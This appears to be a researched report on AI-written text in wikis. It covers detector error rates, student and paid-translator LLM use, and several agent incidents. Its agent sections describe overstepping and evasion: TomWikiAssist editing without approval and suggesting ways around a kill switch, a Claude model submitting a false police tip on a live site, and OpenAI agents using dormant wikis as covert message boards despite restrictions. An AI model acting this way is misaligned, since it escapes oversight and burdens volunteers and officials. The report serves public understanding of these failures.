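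Volunteers also check the contributor's other recent edits, since someone who pasted in one chatbot answer may have pasted in more. They are supposed to talk to the contributor before assuming bad faith. A high detector score alone does not justify the fast-track deletion that English Wikipedia allows for unreviewed AI pages.

Editors who suspect a page but can't deal with it at once can put a warning tag on it. Morgenstern and colleagues collected all 11,882 "AI-generated" tags that editors placed between October 2024 and September 2026. The tags came from 797 editors, but three people placed about 70% of the tags that the researchers could trace to an editor. The number of tags therefore depends heavily on how much time a few volunteers have and is a poor guide to how much AI-drafted text there is.

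About half of the tags came with a written reason. In December 2025, roughly 80% of these reasons named something in the text, such as its vocabulary or structure. By September 2026 fewer than 20% did, and most pointed to an outside page, usually the noticeboard where volunteers discuss suspected AI use. The next editor can no longer tell from the tag alone which sentence looked wrong, though linking to a discussion saves the tagger time and the discussion may be thorough.

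Morgenstern and colleagues did not test whether the tags were correct. They found that people's idea of AI writing depends on where they encounter it. Wikipedia's editors suspected prose that was promotional or too enthusiastic, while the Vermont students they surveyed suspected prose that was neutral and had no opinions. A fabrication written in dull, neutral prose would therefore fit what Wikipedia's editors expect of an article.

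### When a flag is right

The cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models judged correctly about 90% of the time whether AI had written an article. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has "probably falsely accused one editor". This doesn't follow, because the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many of the pages checked were AI-drafted, as with the hoax classifier.

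Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-drafted articles and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, and someone runs it on 10,000 new articles. If 15% are AI-drafted, it flags 1,350 of those 1,500 and 85 of the 8,500 human-written articles, so about 94% of its flags are right. If only 1% are AI-drafted, it flags 90 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 human-written articles. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second only about 48% of its flags are right, and most of the people whose articles it flags did nothing wrong.

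| AI-drafted share of 10,000 articles | AI-drafted articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 85 | 94% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 15% | 90% | 10% | 1,350 | 850 | 61% |

The last row describes the guide's expert, assuming that being right 90% of the time means wrongly flagging 10% of human articles. If this expert checked randomly chosen new articles, nearly four in ten of the articles they tagged would be human-written. The guide's figure of one in ten holds only if about half the pages examined are AI-drafted. That may well be true of pages an editor opened because a search found three catchphrases, but not of new articles in general.

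The third row uses a false-positive rate close to Pangram's on old newspaper pieces. At that rate, a detector stays useful even where AI-drafted articles are rare. For Wiki Education's audit, a 1% rate would mean that people had written about 29 of the 178 flagged articles, and a 0.1% rate would mean about three. In either case, the finding on verification holds for the flagged articles as a group, because staff compared the text with its sources, and the result of that check doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

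### How many new articles are AI-drafted

The same arithmetic applies to any estimate that comes from counting flags. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) illustrates the problem. Uncorrected detector results put a substantial share of AI text on web pages from before anyone could buy access to a language model, and the estimate fell to a low level once the researchers allowed for the detectors' errors and the make-up of their sample. The basic correction for errors is

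true share = (share flagged − wrong-flag rate) / (catch rate − wrong-flag rate).

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) used two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to make an early estimate of the share of new articles drafted by AI. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged just over 5% of new English articles, and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. A flag rate of 5% would mean a true share of about 4.5% if the detectors caught 90% of AI-drafted articles, or nearly 7% if they caught only 60%. Flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy.

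In October 2026 Lebleu gave IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, newer and much higher figures in an interview that IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) also covered. Lebleu put AI-drafted text at about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025, and at 15 to 16% in early 2026. Many drafts never become articles, so these figures don't show that the AI-drafted share of published articles had tripled or quadrupled since 2024.

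The apparent fall is hard to interpret. Across the web as a whole, the corrected estimate rose to about one page in four by August 2026. Wikipedia's rules and warnings may have deterred some people, but English Wikipedia banned most AI-written article text only in March 2026, too late to explain much of a fall that had appeared by early that year. People may also have been pasting in as much AI text as before, with newer models or software that disguises AI prose making it harder to recognise.

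### Warning students as they write

After the audit, Wiki Education tried to catch AI-drafted text before it reached readers. Its course software already tracked participants' edits, and from the second half of 2025 the software sent them to Pangram almost immediately. A flag triggered an automatic email to the student and a ticket for a member of staff. Wiki Education also introduced training that taught participants never to paste a chatbot's output into Wikipedia and explained why. Wiki Education has praised Pangram, but Pangram's makers donated the service.

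The system raised 1,406 alerts in those six months, of which only 314 (22%) concerned live articles. Most of the rest came from early sandbox exercises, such as choosing an article or outlining a contribution, so staff could often intervene before a student had published anything. Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors that autumn, and 217 of them (about 3%) triggered more than one alert. Staff, instructors, other Wikipedians and sometimes the students removed the AI-drafted text from live articles.

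Pangram flagged text that 5% of participants had added to live articles. Wiki Education had projected about 25% from the trend in earlier terms, and credits its warning emails for the difference. But there was no control group, so nobody knows what these students would have done without the emails. The earlier rise might have levelled off anyway as universities set their own rules on AI. Some students may also have learned from the first email to reword a chatbot's text until Pangram passed it, which would lower the number of alerts without making the articles more accurate. Wiki Education could have tested the emails' effect by sending them to only some classes, chosen at random, and then checking a sample of footnotes from both groups.

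The warnings probably had some effect, since the gap is large and some students reverted their own edits as soon as the email arrived. The programme also allowed flagged text back if the instructor could find each fact in the cited source. Many instructors who tried this with work that students insisted was their own came to share the staff's view of chatbots. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the 2026 panel that he could find, "without exception", some way in which flagged text failed the verifiability standard. But he was looking for faults in text he already suspected, and a strict reader might find one in many human-written articles too.

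Wiki Education does not tell students to avoid AI altogether. In seven classes, students filled in an anonymous survey whenever they used an AI tool on the assignment, and 87% of the 102 responses described the tool as helpful. Students used it to find gaps in articles, locate sources and check grammar, and none reported using it to draft text. In these tasks a bad suggestion wastes some of the student's time, but it reaches the article only if the student adds it.

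### Paid translators

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people monthly stipends to translate Wikipedia articles and relies on language models for most of the work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes how OKA's translators came to add false content. Translation ought to be a safer use of a language model, because the facts and footnotes already exist in another edition of Wikipedia.

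Lebleu checked a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, and found that the book page it cited for the family's origins did not mention them. To avoid picking out bad examples, Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list and found more errors. Some cited a different source from the original or included new sentences with no source. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 included whole new paragraphs that cited unrelated material. Lebleu checked too few articles to estimate an error rate for the more than 1,500 that OKA had published, but the errors were not confined to one draft.

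The La Bourdonnaye footnote is another case of failed verification. Such errors are easy to overlook in a translation because a reviewer may reasonably assume that somebody checked the footnote in the original language. The reviewer has to read both languages and compare the articles line by line to find out that the model added or changed it.

OKA's working conditions probably made this comparison less likely. It advertised a job at $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, which would leave a full-time translator two hours per article at the upper end. Other editors complained that many of the translators had poor English and did not read through their work. For one task, OKA told translators to paste an article's opening section into Gemini or ChatGPT and use only the suggestions that improved it without changing the meaning. It had earlier recommended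 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company.

Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, accepted that errors occur but disputed that the organisation pushed people to hurry. He said it paid by the hour and had no fixed quota, and that some of the worst cases came from enthusiastic individuals who had produced an unusual amount for the time they spent. OKA already required translators to check their text against the cited sources. It has now added a second language model that compares each finished draft with the original and lists discrepancies. Zimmermann agreed that this check can fail and said it supplements human review.

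Wikipedia's editors chose not to ban OKA. They decided that a translator who receives four justified warnings for failed verification within six months will be blocked without further warning if another example is found. Editors may then delete that translator's work without examining each article, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

The second part of this rule matters more. After five proven failures, the person who wants to keep the text has to vouch for it, which spares others the work that kept half of Wiki Education's staff busy for a month. But the rule takes effect only after somebody has opened the sources and found those failures. At the advertised pace, a translator could publish 130 to 520 articles in six months, and five bad footnotes might be all that anyone checked.

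Zimmermann objected that the restrictions apply only to OKA and said he would prefer one standard for everybody. He has a point, since a volunteer who pastes in the same translation faces no such rule. But OKA's translators keep a public list of their articles, which makes it practical to enforce a rule for them. Lebleu worried that the rule could put more responsibility on contractors who have little job security.

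### A translation tool that editors built themselves

Editors of Korean Wikipedia also use a language model to translate articles, but their community built the tool, WikiVault, and set its limits. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied WikiVault in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, using the site's edit records and interviews with ten of its users. One interviewee later joined the research team.

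Korean Wikipedia has roughly a tenth as many articles as the English edition but, by one interviewee's account, only about 2.5% as many active contributors. Translating from English is one of the main ways to fill the gaps, and it involves tedious work on links, citation templates and summary boxes. A long-standing editor designed WikiVault to handle that work, with funding from Wikimedia Korea, an association that supports the site. The tool shows the English article and a Korean draft side by side so that users can revise the draft before publishing it.

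WikiVault's developers expected misuse and built in some obstacles. Editors have to switch the tool on in their settings, and a notice tells them that they must review the translation. The software also tags every edit made with WikiVault in the page history. Text pasted from an ordinary chatbot has no such tag, so everyone else in this field has to rely on detectors and chatbot catchphrases to identify it. The developers did not ask the wider community first because they expected a long and unproductive argument about AI. They released WikiVault as a tool they could withdraw if people disliked it.

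Only 55 editors used WikiVault in its first ten months, and nearly 80% of them had made more than 1,000 edits beforehand. They created 7,607 articles, an average of 138 each. That was 11.1% of all new articles on Korean Wikipedia, and WikiVault edits supplied 27% of all the text added.

Editors could not review the translations as fast as they were published. One user compared the English and Korean versions and consulted a third translation, but another usually published the output straight away and planned to look at it later. By the time of the interviews, 3,366 articles were in the category for unreviewed translations. Editors set up a separate list for WikiVault's articles and formed a team to work through it, but the backlog remained, and one supporter of the tool began to fear a complete ban on AI. In February 2026 the community limited how many times a day each user could run WikiVault.

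Song and colleagues also compared 4,360 articles created with WikiVault with others created in the same week on similar subjects. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at first and still 65% longer after twelve weeks. In the week of creation, they were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have some content removed. The gap shrank to 2 points the following week and stayed small after that. Some of the early removals may be creators revising their own drafts, since the measure counts any edit by a person. After the first week, other editors seem to have given these articles no more attention than ordinary ones, even though they had more text to check.

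The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether WikiVault's articles contain fewer fabrications than OKA's. The Korean editors had more experience and could see which edits to review, which are good reasons to expect fewer. WikiVault can also draft an article from web searches when there is nothing to translate, but this feature accounted for only 0.7% of the articles users created with the tool from July 2025 onwards. Two users who tried it found that its sources were unreliable or were blogs and columns they could not cite, and one had to restart the search for sources.

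Even a perfect translation is only as reliable as the original. Several interviewees said they generally trusted the English edition's references, partly because they could not get many of the books in Korea. "Ultimately, you have to trust it," one said. If a footnote in an English article fails verification, a faithful translation copies it along with the claim, much as volunteers once copied Jar'Edo Wens into four other languages. The tag would at least let Korean editors list the pages that came in through WikiVault, although a determined user can get around it.

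## TomWikiAssist, an AI agent with a Wikipedia account

In early 2026, an AI agent began adding articles to English Wikipedia through an account called TomWikiAssist. The agent published the articles without anyone reading them first, whereas Wiki Education's students and OKA's translators had published their work themselves. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent, operated the agent, which used Anthropic's language model Claude.

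### What the agent wrote

Jacobs told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) quotes an interview in which he said he thought there was "a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia" that the agent could probably add. The agent edited existing pages and created several new ones, including articles on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the distant future; Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles; and scalable oversight, which concerns how to supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to check.

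In *The Interrogation*, a post on its blog, TomWikiAssist (2026) wrote that Jacobs had set "a general direction" while the agent picked the specific articles. Jacobs did not review the edits before they went live.

Reports differ on when the agent started. The fullest chronology is The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a newsletter article that dates the first edits to the first week of March. But the agent wrote in a blog post that it had been "editing for weeks" before anyone flagged it, and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) repeats both versions. They can't both be right, since the agent was flagged on 6 March. The newsletter's date seems more reliable because it is based on a review of the discussions on Wikipedia, although a Claude model helped with that review. The number of edits is even less clear. Gizmodo mentions "a number of edits", and the agent described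 itself as "editing at scale".

### The flag, the block and the complaints

Patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated, although The Wikipedian judged the Long Bets article a competent summary that would have passed a casual review. An editor called SecretSpectre posted a message on the account's talk page, using the standard warning for text that looks like a chatbot's and may contain invented citations. TomWikiAssist (2026), in *Being Flagged*, wrote that SecretSpectre had judged the text by its style without checking the citations. The agent may be right, but it could not have known which sources SecretSpectre had opened.

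The agent replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page in which it promised to take responsibility for "verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add". It later wrote that it should have disclosed this at the start.

An editor then posted a "kill switch", a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude and can make it stop responding. The agent stopped posting. Lebleu, who co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup and edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

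Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk pages. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked there what the agent had been for, and a day later it answered at length and named its operator. An editor posted the kill switch again, this time without effect. The agent responded with a formal complaint. It objected to an editor calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and described the kill switch as harassment and questions about its operator as an attack on a private person. It also asked any uninvolved editor to take the matter to the administrators' noticeboard, which it could not use while blocked. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page as well.

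The agent could still post on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *The Interrogation*, dated 12 March, called the block "Fair" but objected that editors had asked about the agent and not about its edits. The post did not mention the agent's own complaint. On Moltbook, the agent described the kill switch and suggested ways around it.

Jacobs may have prompted these posts, though they look like the protests of an independent author and many headlines treated them that way. After 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* broke the story, Gizmodo highlighted his admission that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The kill switch also points to his involvement. *The Interrogation* claims that the string has no effect on the agent, but The Wikipedian reports that the first attempt to use it silenced the agent. An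 editor who searched the agent's public code history found that the operator had changed the code between the first and second attempts. The agent chose its edits alone, but a person was evidently maintaining it during the dispute.

### Whether anything was false

Nobody appears to have shown that any of the agent's content was false. The case is therefore evidence that an agent can add unreviewed articles to Wikipedia, but not that this one added fabrications.

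In *Being Flagged*, the agent wrote that before adding a citation, it confirmed the details of research papers in an online repository, looked up DOIs in Crossref, and compared factual claims with the cited sources. It admitted to smaller errors, such as wrong years, citation templates filled in incorrectly, and poor judgements about which subjects deserved an article. It also wrote that it corrected faulty citations in the Constitutional AI article the same day an editor called Mariamnei pointed them out.

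The first two checks would catch a non-existent reference but not failed verification, because a Crossref lookup only confirms that a paper exists. The third check would catch failed verification, but the only evidence that the agent made this check is its own statement. A language model can write "I verify citations" whether or not the software around it ever opened a source. Jacobs's logs might settle the question, and an editor would settle it by comparing the three articles with their footnotes line by line.

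Editors later replaced the Long Bets article with a redirect to another page, though archived copies of the text survive. Editors sometimes redirect an article because they think its subject doesn't need its own page, so the redirect doesn't show that the article was wrong. The fate of the other two articles is less clear.

### Why bot rules fit agents badly

Jacobs did not apply for the approval that the bot policy requires. The agent gave several explanations. According to IBTimes UK, it called going ahead without approval a plausible interpretation of the rules, and in a later post it attributed its handling of the policies to "motivated reasoning". Malwarebytes reports that it disliked how slow the approval process was. A model asked for a reason will produce one, which may have little to do with what caused the behaviour. In any case, the policy makes the operator responsible for applying.

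Editors had been discussing agents since mid-February in a thread on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's general discussion forum. By the time The Wikipedian wrote about it, more than 36 people had posted over 140 comments. Some argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that an agent can cause concern without editing quickly or in bulk. Neither a limit of twenty edits a minute nor a rule requiring approval to create 25 or 50 pages would restrict an account that writes three articles in a week.

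The supervised trial has a similar weakness. An ordinary bot repeats one task, so fifty good edits are a fair guide to the next five thousand. They are a weaker guide for an agent, which composes something new each time. It might write well about Constitutional AI, which has plenty of online sources, and badly about a village that appears in two out-of-print books.

One editor in the thread argued that it made no practical difference whether TomWikiAssist was an agent or a person pretending to be one. That is true of the block, since editors would have stopped either. The difference matters more for planning, because a person can keep up the pretence on only a limited number of accounts.

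### Holding an operator to account

Under the bot policy, the operator is responsible for everything a bot does, so it was sensible for Lebleu to ask the agent whether Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to do so itself. But editors were relying on the agent for the answer, and a language model can invent a person's name as easily as a book title, or name a real person who has nothing to do with the account.

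Checking the operator's name was also awkward, because Wikipedia strictly forbids "outing", or revealing another user's real identity. An editor who searched for the operator and posted the results might well have broken that rule. The Wikipedian asks whether any human has broken it when software publishes the name. One editor asked the agent for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, which it declined to give. The editor then emailed the agent's account to ask, "Is this Bryan?", but the agent did not reply.

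Jacobs later spoke to journalists as the agent's operator, so the agent's statement on this point was true. But the editors had to decide what to do before they could know that. A block also stops only the account. If an operator opens another one under a new name, editors have to recognise the agent again, because nothing in an ordinary edit ties it to a person. A signed agent identity might provide that link.

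Volunteers who turn an agent away may also face personal attacks. Malwarebytes reports that a month before the TomWikiAssist block, another AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software developer who had refused its changes to an open-source project. The agent later apologised.

### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, at the Administrators' Noticeboard. The main evidence for this case is The Wikipedian's short report. HermeneuticMind used a language model to edit a range of articles, ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. It never disclosed what it was. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it.

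"Suspected" is the right word, because a person who pasted in a chatbot's text and ignored messages could have left the same record. The silence doesn't show which it was, since an agent without access to its talk page would not see a warning. TomWikiAssist answered editors because its software gave it that access.

The two cases give future operators who want to keep an account running good reason to tell the agent to say nothing, because TomWikiAssist's admission confirmed what patrollers suspected and made it easy to block. Editors noticed both accounts, and as with the human hoaxes, these cases can't show how many others went unnoticed.

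### English Wikipedia's rules on AI text

TomWikiAssist was blocked under the bot policy, which governs how an account operates, about two weeks before Wikipedia banned AI text. Some reports confused the block with the ban. English Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text developed separately from the bot policy, in three steps.

The first was a deletion rule, speedy deletion criterion G15, which editors adopted in August 2025. It lets an administrator delete an AI-written page without the usual discussion, which can take a week, if the page shows clear signs that nobody reviewed it, such as remarks addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. TomWikiAssist said that no human had reviewed its articles, but if their citations were real, the articles lacked the signs that G15 requires.

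The second step restricted new articles. On 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025), Wikipedia adopted a short guideline saying that editors should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch. The guideline's page, *Writing articles with large language models*, summarized this as "Don't do it." The rule covered the agent's new articles but not its additions to existing ones. Many editors regarded it as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

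The third step closed that gap on 20 March 2026, when editors adopted a new version that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite any article content. IBTimes UK reports the vote as 40 to 2, which fits Adair's description of overwhelming support among more than 40 participants. That is a small group to set a rule for more than seven million articles, though Wikipedia's editors often settle rules in discussions that only the most interested join.

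Wikipedia's guideline on large language models has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and adopt some after human review, if the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. On 22 March, the guideline allowed "refinements" to an editor's own writing. Within a week the wording had narrowed to "basic copyedits", which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes. An agent that writes and publishes without a person does not qualify for the first exception, because no human reviews its suggestions and it has no writing of its own to correct.

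Because this is a guideline, editors should generally follow it but may make exceptions. Under the guideline, style alone can't justify sanctions, because some people naturally write like a language model. Editors should consider whether the text meets the content policies and look at the person's other recent edits. This protects honest writers, but volunteers still have to read the sources.

### The argument over the ban

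Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, said that an earlier one had seemed unlikely to last because editors were divided over AI. Lebleu told reporters that by March cautious optimism was giving way to "genuine worry" (repeated in Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). Administrators were receiving more and more reports about language models, and editors "were being overwhelmed" (quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*).

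Much of the case for the ban is that people who publish text they haven't read leave volunteers to read it. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Lebleu told Adair that agents make the problem worse because one can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person with a chatbot. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, valued the rule for its clarity. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, liked its spirit but thought it wasn't strict enough.

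Jacobs called the block an "overreaction". He also objected to the kill switch and to the attempts to find out who he was. In an interview introduced by Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said that people seemed "quite disoriented and terrified" but that he was trying to empathise with them.

Jacobs has some good points. Editors did not show that the agent had invented anything, and it disclosed what it was soon after the first warning. The kill switch was also a clumsy remedy, since he could defeat it by changing his code, while the block held. But the block seems justified, because Jacobs could have applied for a supervised trial. He instead released an agent whose articles he had not read and left strangers to check their accuracy.

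The guideline of 20 March forbids a paragraph written by a model even if it is perfectly sourced and a careful editor has checked it. Its supporters accept this because volunteers would otherwise have to judge each paragraph separately, which takes far longer than generating one. Whether the rule reduces fabrications will depend on how often editors recognise AI text, since an undisclosed agent can break it unnoticed, as it could the old rule.

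### A false tip to the police

TomWikiAssist's articles may have been accurate, but another Claude-based agent certainly submitted false information, though to an official inbox rather than a community-maintained record. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about one of the murders.

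The task partly explains the result. A tip form is for people who know something about a crime, so a model that has to invent an example task for a page with such a form, and then perform it, is likely to invent a witness. The serious failure was that the model submitted the form on a live site.

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after the model submitted it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October. Landymore (2026) reported the police's anger in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. In their statement, the police pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

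Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the known cases as having "minimal real-world impact". That description seems fair for this tip, but only because a spam filter caught it.

Anthropic was clearly responsible for the false tip. It had made the model, set the task and run the test, and it reported the incident itself, yet the police still waited 81 days. Wikipedia's editors flagged TomWikiAssist within about a week of its first edits, if The Wikipedian's dates are right, because the articles were public and patrollers were reading them. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic and the tip site could have seen the false tip.

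## Agents writing to wikis that few people watch

Many small wikis have no patrollers, only a volunteer who checks them occasionally. DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had about 20 edits in the decade before 2026, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. AI agents run by OpenAI began posting there in May 2026 and had made more than 15,000 edits by late June. The agents posted the text themselves, so this case and the related ones below are evidence about AI agents, not about people pasting chatbot output.

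The figure of 15,000 comes from *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter that made the incident public on 4 September. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DSEWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites the researchers examined. ICT Business places all 18,000 on DSEWiki, apparently confusing the two totals. By any of these counts, the wiki received more edits in two months than it would have in thousands of years at its old pace.

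### One volunteer's cleanup

According to Business Today (2026), the site's volunteer moderator noticed spam on 2 June. Two weeks later, the agents were making thousands of edits a week. The moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages one at a time, every evening for six weeks.

At the worst point, the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. At those rates, each day of posting added three days of work to the backlog. The edits stopped on 22 June, but the moderator needed another five weeks to delete what was left.

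The moderator's deletions probably didn't stop the agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity ended abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The moderator had no contact with OpenAI, but the researchers who studied the site took this to mean that the company's staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity.

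DSEWiki's moderator noticed the problem at most about a month after the agents began posting in May, which is fairly quick if survival time ends when somebody flags the text. But many pages stayed up long after that, because one person could not delete them fast enough. On a wiki with a single moderator, a bad page can stay up for weeks after it is flagged, whereas English Wikipedia usually removes one within a day or so.

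The agents were also easy to notice because they made so many edits. Anyone who opens the recent changes list on a nearly dormant wiki and finds thousands of new entries will know something is wrong. Two or three short posts on a page nobody had opened since 2015 might have stayed there for years.

### Notes and answers, not invented articles

Most of the posts were working notes and answers that the agents left for one another while they worked on research questions, apparently as part of OpenAI's tests. The agents were not supposed to write to the web. They did not fill the wiki with invented articles about programming languages, and a German programmer who found their pages would probably have been more puzzled than misled.

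Some of the shared answers may have been wrong, but nobody appears to have checked them, so the incident is little evidence of how much of the agents' text was false. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman described the behaviour as falling short of hacking and in some ways "closer to spam". The incident shows that agents can add thousands of entries to a neglected wiki, and DSEWiki would have been no better at keeping out invented entries than it was at keeping out the agents' notes.

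False statements about the incident did get into a different record, the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The monitor collects reports of AI incidents and publishes AI-generated summaries of them. In OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), the summary gives May 2023 as the start of the activity. A second entry for the same incident, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), gives spring 2024. These dates are too early by three years and two years, respectively.

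The monitor is not community-maintained, and both summaries are labelled as AI-generated. But a reader who found only one entry would have no obvious reason to doubt its date, and someone counting incidents by year could count the same event twice, under two different years, both wrong.

### How outsiders worked out what it was

The moderator had seen the posts in early June, but nobody publicly identified them as the work of AI agents for another three months. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found them in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. They recognised agents by the speed of the edits and the narrow technical questions, which resembled those AI companies use to test models, according to Seetharaman and Satter.

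Connecting the agents to a particular company took more work. About half of the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose a name like that. eSecurity Planet reports that 98.5% of the suspected edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other customers. The researchers also found traffic from the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT, and visits from addresses associated with OpenAI.

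Each of these clues is weak or ambiguous alone, but it would be odd for all of them to point to the same company by chance. OpenAI removed most of the doubt on 5 September, when it acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). TomWikiAssist had named its operator when an editor asked, but DSEWiki's moderator would have needed server logs, and some idea of what to look for in them, to get as far as the researchers did.

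Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before the report came out. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish a framework for doing so.

The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. Under the EU's AI Act, Nolan explains, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. The report goes to a regulator, so it does not by itself warn the person who runs the affected site.

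Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides the hosting and software for DSEWiki and five other affected wikis. He told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not contacted him. In his view, responsibility for the hours that DSEWiki's operator had spent cleaning up lies "with the people and organizations behind" the AI, and he thought it was important not to blame the AI itself.

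### More sites, and different counts

After the report came out, other people began searching for the same agents elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the first group had left behind. He was sharing new sites within a few hours.

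By 9 September, six individuals and groups had differing lists of sites. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported at least 12, while volunteers Axios interviewed had traced 14. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the differences to how people counted and to the search still being under way. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten sites.

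The sites included other wikis, text-sharing pages, link shorteners at two universities, and RubyGems, the public package registry for the Ruby programming language. Many were obscure, such as a hobbyist site, about twenty years old, on text-editing software and a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008.

The chemistry wiki is better evidence than DSEWiki of how long agents' text can go unnoticed. Agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, and investigators found them only in September. The teacher may have spotted them earlier, but did not reply to Reuters, and neither did the owners of the other small sites it contacted. One person could review that many edits, but someone who no longer opens the site could easily miss them.

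Axios notes that most of the finds from these searches were a handful of posts, that much of the activity had no independent confirmation, and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. Some of the posts may have nothing to do with OpenAI. Searching for known names and phrases also misses agents that used different ones, and sites whose owners deleted the posts and kept no history. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx told Reuters.

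### What more watchers do to survival time

A simple model helps to explain why the number of watchers matters so much. Suppose that *w* people keep an eye on a wiki, that each of them looks at its changes *r* times a day at random moments, and that at each look a person has a probability *p* of recognising a particular fabrication. Somebody then catches it at an average rate of *w* × *r* × *p* per day, so its average survival time in days is

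1 / (*w* × *r* × *p*).

The numbers below are made up to show how the formula behaves.

| People watching | How often each one looks | Chance of recognising it at each look | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Daily | 25% | About 5 hours |
| 2 | Daily | 25% | 2 days |
| 1 | Weekly | 25% | 4 weeks |
| 1 | Weekly | 5% | 20 weeks |
| 0 | Never | None | Until an outsider happens to find it |

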